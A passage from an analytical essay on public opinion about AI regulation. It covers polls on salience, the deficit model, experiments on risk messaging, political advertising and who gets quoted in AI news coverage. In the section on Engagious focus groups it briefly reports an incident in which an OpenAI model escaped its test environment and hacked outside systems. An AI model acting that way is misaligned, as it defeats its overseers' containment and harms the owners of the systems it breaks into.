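Each person then compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let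 technology firms write the rules. This method reveals priorities better than a simple question about regulation, because respondents who like both proposals still have to choose one.

### How much AI matters to voters

Culpepper's argument about business power depends on salience, and these polls measure salience much less well than preferences. Toscano and Stone asked parents who were registered to vote what they worried about for their children's future. AI's effect on job prospects worried 38%, the same share as the country's political direction and well above climate change (21%), but below health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). Parents could pick several worries, so the results show that AI had become a common worry by January 2026, but not that it would decide many votes.

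To test the effect on votes more directly, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centres' power supply. They assigned the party and policy at random and asked whether the policy made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who supported liability. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state laws, although those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly opposed.

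Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but it cannot show how much AI would matter in a real election. Each respondent had just answered questions about AI and knew only one thing about the candidate, whereas a real campaign also covers prices, immigration and the candidate's character. The liability question may also have measured concern for children as much as concern about AI. Toscano and Stone themselves advise readers to be cautious about what people say about changing their vote.

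The 2026 polls give only hints about whether people came to care more about AI during the year. In June, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without caring more about it themselves. By October, according to Ortutay and Sanders, data centres had become prominent in major election races. This attention may not lead to rules on dangerous models, because a politician can satisfy voters who are angry about a local data centre by moving it elsewhere.

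Voters who do care about AI may also not know whom to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would handle it better. A party risks little by ignoring a popular demand if voters don't expect the other party to meet it.

### Whether knowledge would increase concern

If the deficit model is right, people who know more about science should worry more about the dangers scientists have identified. In 2012 Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested this for climate change. They asked roughly 1,500 American adults to rate the risk from climate change, and tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. They also measured whether each person preferred a hierarchical society in which people look after themselves or a more equal one with shared responsibilities.

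The people with the highest scores were slightly less worried on average. The correlation between scientific knowledge and concern was about −0.05, so knowledge accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the differences in concern. But concern tended to rise with knowledge and skill among people with egalitarian values and to fall among people with hierarchical and individualist values, so disagreement was greatest among the most capable people.

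Kahan's explanation resembles Caplan's account of voters. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they can lose their friends' respect by holding the wrong one. People who reason well may use that skill to defend whatever their group believes.

Later work supports the pattern but suggests it may not be general. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff examined national survey data and found that more educated and scientifically literate Americans were more divided about climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research. They found little sign of this for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. The pattern may therefore appear only where political or religious groups have already taken sides.

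The type of knowledge also matters. Kahan and colleagues tested knowledge of general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. In 2016 Jing Shi and colleagues tested knowledge of climate change itself in six countries and found that people who knew more about its causes were more concerned, even after allowing for their values. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand questioned Kahan's explanation in 2020, pointing out that people who start with different beliefs, or trust different sources, can reason honestly from the same evidence and still disagree. These correlations don't show what effect teaching people more would have.

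So far, AI looks more like genetically modified food than climate change. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions about facial recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic. People who answered all three correctly were more supportive of regulation than others, while political ideology made no clear difference. This gives the deficit model some support. But knowing what a deepfake is doesn't mean understanding AI's dangers, and people who are already worried may read more about AI.

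Democrats and Republicans could still divide over AI. They differed by only about five points on mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but by 11 points in Anthropic's survey, where 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted government involvement. If AI becomes a partisan issue, Kahan's work suggests that the best-informed voters may disagree most. Teaching people about AI would then do less to build agreement than it might now.

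### Weaknesses of the polls

Organisations with a cause commissioned many of these polls. The Institute for Family Studies has campaigned against pre-emption. Anthropic used its own survey to introduce policies it already supported, including mandatory safety tests. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. The coalition called AI a "vote-moving issue". Sponsors decide which questions to ask and which results to promote, though this doesn't mean that any pollster invented an answer.

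Toscano and Stone also showed people an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, who wanted to remove red tape and build more AI infrastructure. More people agreed with it (35%) than disagreed (21%). A sponsor on the other side, such as an industry group, could have published that result alone and truthfully reported that Americans favour deregulation. The strong agreement between the sponsored polls and those of Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC is therefore better evidence than any sponsored poll alone.

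The form of a question can also make people seem more certain than they are. Rainie and Anderson made respondents choose between a statement that AI would undermine human purpose and one that it would help people find more of it. Respondents split 64% to 36%, with nobody recorded as undecided. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and the question didn't specify whether the switch meant cutting a data centre's power, licensing the chips or something else. In the same poll, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

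Many people may also form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that much of the public has no settled view on many issues and answers almost at random. Lundgren and Tallberg's data show that some people hold their preferences about AI only weakly. Respondents chose the first proposal shown 55.8% of the time, almost 12 points more often than the second. The order affected their choices about as much as whether a proposal was designed for safety.

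This did not distort the main result, because safety and innovation proposals appeared first equally often. About 39% of respondents also failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, although the check was hard. Those who passed preferred safety slightly more strongly, so careless answers seem to have lowered the measured public support for safety.

Finally, people can support a rule in a survey without giving anything up. The Change Research and Gallup questions mention a drawback, but it affects the country rather than the respondent personally. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept a more expensive chatbot or a longer wait for a new medicine. In Anthropic's survey, 48% named curing diseases as one of their top three hopes for AI, so some of those who want slower development might change their minds if they thought it would delay a cure.

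### Wanting rules without understanding the technology

People can want rules for a technology even when they know they don't understand it well. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Yet support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans, it rose from 43% to 68%. Suddenly seeing what AI could do may have affected officials' views more than learning how it worked.

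A German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 also suggests that knowledge of AI regulation and demand for it have different sources. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that people were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI law if they were interested in AI and looked for information. Support for legal requirements depended more on people's politics and on whether they thought the planned rules were adequate. These results are correlations, so they do not prove what caused people's answers.

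This evidence counts heavily against the simplest public-ignorance explanation for why the United States has few AI rules, which is that people don't know enough to want them. The AI Policy Institute found 78% support for mandatory standards, which would still be a majority if bad polling had exaggerated it by 20 points. Bills have failed despite this kind of support.

Public ignorance could still cause inaction indirectly, by making it easier to block the regulation that voters want. Suppose 80% of voters want AI regulation, but only 5% could tell a strict law from a weak one. A legislature could then pass the weak law, claim to have met the demand and lose very few votes, because most voters wouldn't recognise the law as weak. Rational ignorance predicts this, and voters' ignorance also gives companies a reason to fight over definitions and exemptions that most voters will never read.

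## Experiments on whether messages change minds

A poll can show that people who fear AI also want rules for it, but not whether frightening more people would increase demand for rules. To find out, researchers can show a message to a randomly chosen group and show everyone else something different or nothing. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers comes either from the message or from chance.

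Suppose 65% of people who read a warning support a rule, compared with 60% of people who saw no message. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 50 with 1,000 people in each group, and almost half the time with 100 in each.

Even with random assignment, an experiment can differ from ordinary life. Most of the experiments on AI measured opinions within minutes of a single message that nobody disputed. Outside a survey, people hear opposing arguments, hear the same message many times, forget it, or never notice it.

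### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public bodies assess risk, recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The best test of this claim on individuals is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and preregistered all of them, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. The experiments had 3,000 American participants in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800.

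Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

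The effects of the catastrophe headlines were:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

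An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points in May. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

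The paper's title slightly overstates this evidence. Hoes and Gilardi also write in their discussion that reading about existential risks does not reduce concern for immediate harms, but in their results section they report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Still, if reading about extinction made people much less worried about bias or job losses, experiments of this size should have detected it.

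A person can rate two dangers as high, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them, as does an editor with one front page. The control group saw no headlines, so the experiments tested the effect of adding news about extinction to what people already knew. But in a newspaper, an article on extinction may replace one on biased hiring software. Readers would then learn less about bias, even if the extinction article did not reduce their concern about it.

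*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Many critics were worried about institutions from the start. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. To test whether such concerns do distract policymakers, researchers would have to look at hearings, budgets and news coverage.

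### From opinion to action

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). An optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and a balanced one combined the two.

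Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When people read both sides, the pessimistic message still had the larger effect. The balanced statement raised support for intervention by 4.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the other two effects.

The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. The warning raised concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. If people used arguments only to defend what their group already believes, as Kahan's work on climate change suggests they may, the statements should have made the two camps disagree more.

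The pessimistic statement increased the number of people who wanted politicians to act, but it did not significantly change the share who said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject. That share was 45% in the group that read nothing, and the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by about three points. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org.

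The effect on opinion also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. A follow-up of that size could have missed a difference of two or three points, but would probably have detected one of nearly seven. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened in between, and may have made participants forget a short statement about AI.

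### Arguments in AI's favour

Companies would like people to believe that AI helps the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this kind of argument on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy and speeds the move away from fossil fuels, while others read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. Each text gave only one side, much like the selected evidence in the models of propaganda.

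Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read neither text gave an average rating of 8.5. The favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4, so a few paragraphs changed what many people believed about a subject they knew little about. The effect was almost the same whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

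Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. On a scale of the same length, the favourable text lowered it by 4.2 points, which could be chance, and the unfavourable text raised it by 5.4. The favourable text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, and made people keener on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines. The comparison is imperfect because that text was about energy-saving buildings, which are more relevant to the subsidy than to the regulation. But it suggests that a company could use such messages to gain customers and public money without greatly reducing demand for regulation.

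Politicians and companies also argue that the United States must not fall behind China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early experiment published in 2019, gave some Americans a short news article in which a national security official called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead. The article barely changed their views. An article in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced support for investing more in military AI. A similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to common humanity, had little effect.

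That experiment is a weak guide to the present because it took place years before ChatGPT and its questions were about military investment and cooperation with China, not domestic safety rules. Recent polls suggest that many people want American leadership in AI but don't accept it as a reason to oppose stricter rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of that leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but nobody asked them what they would give up for it. The poll that Swartz described included that trade-off, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. In a better test, researchers would present the China argument to a random half of the respondents before asking all of them about a particular safety law.

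The main audience for this argument may be officials rather than the public. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The argument could still persuade officials even if it fails with voters, and none of these experiments tested officials.

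### Extinction, jobs and a real incident

People who campaign for AI regulation have tested their own messages. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

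This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Messages about jobs ranked highest, but people in the accompanying focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

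The four researchers work in advocacy and campaigning, including at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail, which makes the ranking more credible. Their advice deserves more scrutiny, because they recommend that campaigners begin with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This isn't lying, since the harms to jobs and children are real, but a parent who signed a petition about chatbots might not know that its organisers were mainly worried about catastrophic risks, and people would object if a company did the same.

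In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions moment by moment as they listened to a script. The firm found a way to make catastrophe more believable. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six specific policies, including government tests of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these policies to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

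In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer saw the idea of a future catastrophe as scaremongering. A script in favour of AI did badly because participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy.

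The focus groups can't establish that the incident made the August script more persuasive, although a real event could plausibly persuade people who discount an executive's prediction because the executive may be trying to sell something. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to the July or August script, so the August groups may simply have been easier to persuade. People in a focus group also influence one another, and there are too few of them to represent the country. The optimistic script may have failed only because Engagious wrote it poorly, and an AI company would presumably have written a better one.

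### Readers who already know the subject

Some warnings change opinions in a single sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, participants thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Campaigners might not welcome these results, because safety testing is one of the main remedies they propose.

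Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their own earlier ones, not with those of a control group. Their main experiment, which randomly assigned 718 other people, tested whether describing AI as something that thinks and decides affects readers differently from describing it in more technical terms. It found little or no difference. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human.

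An audience at Harvard changed its views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. The study had no comparison group, and because the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, the general public would probably change its estimates less.

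Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI with no mention of extinction. The experts' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Of the 111 experts who began the survey, only 87 reached the final part, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

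Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research, and suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That would support the deficit model, but the worried experts may have read the research because they were already worried, and a short text did little to change the minds of the less worried.

Familiarity also mattered in the most elaborate of these studies, which used AI to persuade people but was not about AI risk. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about their own lives, then wrote a story in which a policy failure affected them personally. An AI system wrote the opening and suggested how to continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to medical training that delayed an appointment with a specialist. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack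 on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

Both stories made the danger feel closer than an expert-written story on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy views was 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security, enough to move an average person past about 70% of those who had read the expert's story, but only 0.16 for science funding. In the science funding experiment, the policy views of people who already knew something about the subject barely changed.

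AI risk probably falls between the two subjects, since most people have heard a lot about AI but few know the details. If personal stories do change minds about AI, anyone can use them. A safety group could ask people to imagine losing their job to a machine, and a company could ask them to imagine a safety law delaying a cure until it was too late for their mother.

### How political advertising compares

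Researchers know more about advertisements for candidates than about messages on AI. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomised experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential election. The average effects were small regardless of who paid for the advertisement, who saw it or what message it carried.

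Field experiments have had similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million views had only a small effect on actual votes. They also cite evidence that such effects disappear quickly. A review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded that in general elections, the effects of early persuasion wear off by election day and late persuasion reliably fails.

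Advertising works better where voters know less. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, political scientist Lynn Vavreck reports that ads have significantly larger, though still small, effects in less prominent races, such as those for the House of Representatives. This is consistent with the As-If Machine experiments. It may also explain why a statement about AI could move opinion by nearly seven points, since most voters have much firmer views about presidential candidates than about AI.

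The number of advertisements also matters more than how good each one is. Suppose a warning raises support for a rule by 6 points, and half of the effect disappears every week. After two months almost nothing is left. But if a campaign repeats the warning every week and each repetition adds another 6 points, the effect eventually swings between 6 points just before each repetition and 12 just after. Real repetitions probably add less each time, and an opponent with the same budget could cancel them out. We can therefore learn little from a single-message experiment about a campaign in which only one side can afford to keep advertising. AI companies and their critics have both begun to spend heavily on elections.

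### Informing people and manipulating them

These experiments give limited support to the view that people only need to be informed. A warning can raise demand for action, especially among people who had not thought about the danger. But most people in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues wanted politicians to intervene before they had read anything, and the focus groups supported specific rules without believing in a catastrophe. Convincing more people that AI is dangerous would add to an existing majority. It would do little to make the issue more salient unless it also made people willing to sign, call or vote, which the pessimistic statement did not do.

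Some beliefs are easy to manipulate. A short one-sided text considerably changed Americans' views on AI and the environment, and most of them could not have known what it left out. So a company can give people a false impression of a technical point with little effort.

Turning people against regulation looks much harder. The optimistic statement lowered support for intervention by 2.6 points, from 64% to about 61%. It would take six such statements to bring support below half, even if they all worked equally well, nobody forgot them and nobody argued back. A decades-long campaign like the cigarette makers' might have a larger effect than any experiment can measure. But a company that only needs to stop one bill can concentrate on the few people who will decide, instead of trying to change public opinion.

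## Who speaks in news coverage, and what chatbots say about their makers

People learn about AI from news reports, social media and, increasingly, chatbots. The manufactured-confusion explanation would be more plausible if AI companies strongly influenced the content of these sources. Researchers have tested this by counting who gets quoted in the news and asking chatbots about their makers' scandals.

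### How researchers count voices

The usual method is content analysis. Researchers choose a sample of articles and write rules for classifying their contents, which several coders then apply. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from the two years before ChatGPT came out for the term "artificial intelligence". They left out "AI" because it brought up too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials. After they dropped articles that only mentioned AI in passing, 1,588 of 2,594 remained. Eleven coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who had offered it.

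Coders sometimes disagree, so researchers give them some of the same articles and calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders guessing at random between two categories would agree half the time, so 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. Zai and colleagues' coders scored a κ of 0.72 on the type of speaker, which had eight categories, so they must have agreed about 76% of the time.

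The rules for counting speakers can affect the results more than who applies them. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations in these articles, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. When Zai and colleagues had software analyse the articles, politicians came first with 32.8% and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software counted people who were the subject of a sentence, so a politician could count as a voice in the debate just by visiting a laboratory.

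### Who gets quoted

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, published an early count of the topics and sources in news coverage of AI. Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises the results, which cover eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

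Academic experts in the news often had industry ties too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that the 16% of AI scholars affiliated with industry received 64.8% of news mentions but only 18.3% of academic citations. Per person, they appeared in the news almost ten times as often as other scholars.

Two later counts are now standard evidence that industry dominates the news. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites both to support its claim that mainstream coverage of AI is "consistently aligned with Big Tech".

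*Selective Perspectives*, by Hanna Barakat of The Maybe, found that 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times*' AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry and 6% worked for civil society organisations. The Maybe is a media studio and consultancy that campaigns against the power of technology companies. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) adds that the newspaper called industry insiders "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Neither summary gives the number of articles or the agreement between coders, so it is hard to tell how precise the 67% is.

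Quoting someone in the industry may not help the industry. One of Barakat's examples is an article about a judge dismissing a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that studies online hate. An article like that can quote X and still embarrass it. Dario Amodei also counts as an industry voice when he warns that AI could be catastrophic.

The second count, by Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden of the research firm Rootcause, covered 1,000 articles in 2023. Companies were by far the most quoted, and the 25 most-quoted people and organisations included nobody from civil society. But a top-25 list favours a sector with a few famous leaders. If Sam Altman were quoted in 30 articles and 100 campaigners were quoted in one each, the campaigners together would have more than three times as many quotations, but none would make the list.

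Neither study shows whether quoting industry changes what an article says. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined this question in 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. They classified sources by whether they had a stake in the AI product under discussion, so university researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake. Their coders generally agreed closely, scoring above 0.80 on a measure similar to κ.

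| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference is large, but the sources may not have caused it. A reporter writing about a promising new product will probably call its maker, and one investigating a biased algorithm will probably call the people it harmed. Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. Of the *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% were mostly about drawbacks, compared with 7% of such articles in the *Wall Street Journal*.

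Giving critics half the quotations would not necessarily inform readers better. In simulations of balanced journalism, readers learned slowly when reporters gave two unequal sides the same space. Counting quotations also doesn't measure what readers come to believe. Pew's polls found that Americans grew more concerned about AI between 2021 and 2025, so the industry's prominence in the news has not reassured the public, though concern might have risen further if reporters had quoted more critics.

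### Whether coverage has become more critical

Newspapers cover AI risks far more than they used to. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to these risks rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

Coverage of AI has also grown greatly, so this doesn't mean that the typical AI article has become gloomier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that reported incidents are increasing but remain a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. If newspapers went from 1,000 AI stories a year to 10,000, and one in ten was always about an incident, readers could see ten times as many alarming stories without any change in how journalists treat the subject.

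The evidence on the tone of AI coverage is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes how *New York Times* coverage shifted from largely optimistic to more critical between 1986 and 2016. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles from the year before ChatGPT were still slightly more likely to stress benefits (46%) than costs (37%). But grandiose promises were rare, and less common than complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations. Studies of the period after ChatGPT's release disagree about whether positive coverage still dominates.

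North American coverage of AI is more cautious than coverage elsewhere. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to extract a "moral" from each of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between 2022 and 2024. For comparison, the models also processed 4,000 articles that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else. About 33% of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. However, 41% of the North American comparison articles were negative, so coverage of AI there was slightly less negative than coverage of other subjects.

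North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles of similar negativity, which suggests that much of it reflects generally negative reporting. That adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI usually makes an article negative. The foreign papers may not be a neutral standard, since *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study that found almost no mention of risk in Chinese state-aligned media.

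Some critics think news coverage of AI is too alarmist. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says media were "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023, including a TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". It criticizes reporters for overlooking the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping movements whose members have long warned about AI and have shaped the debate about its risks.

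Such stories were rare before ChatGPT. Only a few of the 208 articles Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. But counting articles can understate how many people see a warning, because it treats a magazine cover the same as a short item on an inside page. Rootcause also studied 30,000 YouTube videos, and those about global or existential risks had extremely high numbers of plays per video, according to The Maybe's *Insight Session*. Content analysis can't determine whether the coverage is too alarmist, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

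A different complaint is that journalists treat AI's spread as unavoidable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, which found little systematic hype but a recurring assumption that AI would transform society whatever anyone did. Co-author João Magalhães says this served the interests of big technology companies. Many warnings about AI contain the same assumption, which could discourage even worried people from demanding rules.

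Coverage may also divide along party lines. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that attention to nearly every type of AI risk varied between them. In the United States, left- and right-leaning outlets emphasised different risks and described them in politicised language. Such differences could help make AI a partisan issue, as climate change already is.

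### Why reporters rely on companies

Companies are convenient sources. J. Scott Brennen, who led the 2018 British study, pointed out that newsrooms had cut specialist science and technology reporting. A reporter can write up a product launch in an afternoon, but finding out whether the product works takes much longer and may require expertise the newsroom no longer has.

Companies also choose who interviews their executives and who can try a model before its release, so reporters may hesitate to offend them. Birhane and colleagues argue that journalists have to help spread the industry's narratives "or face exclusion". This claim is hard to test because a content analysis cannot include stories reporters decided not to write.

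Newspapers also have financial ties to the industry. Technology companies buy advertising and run the search engines and social networks that bring newspapers readers, and some AI companies now pay publishers for the right to use their articles. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The *Journal* was the most favourable of the three papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, but those articles appeared about two years before the deal, so its business readership is a likelier explanation.

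Two other cases suggest that money influences coverage less than one might expect. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, which gave it a financial reason to cover them harshly. Barakat's sample began the next month, and two-thirds of the people quoted still came from the industry. Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, the same month Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. A few cases can't rule out less visible pressure. Researchers could test this better by comparing coverage before and after publishers signed such deals with coverage by publishers that never did.

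Both sides also fund journalism. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, a charity that supports local news, partly to help newsrooms experiment with AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included the Future of Life Institute, pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. The Pulitzer Center (2025), which also funds reporting on AI, argues that society "loses an important ally" when the media get caught up in hype.

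A funder can shape coverage without telling anyone what to write, by choosing reporters who already share its concerns. Drug companies did something similar in Holman and Bruner's account, choosing researchers whose methods suited them. The reporters' articles may be accurate, but readers will see more stories on the subjects the funder cares about.

Funders influence research on the media, too. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* announces that the fund supported Rootcause's research, which found that industry monopolises AI coverage. The fund also supports Birhane's laboratory, which cites Rootcause's results, and is offering €2 million through a programme to build civil society's "narrative power". Birhane and colleagues disclose their funding, and none of this makes the figures wrong. But the fund has an interest in the conclusion that industry dominates the debate,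 just as a company would have in the opposite one.

### Who gets heard on X

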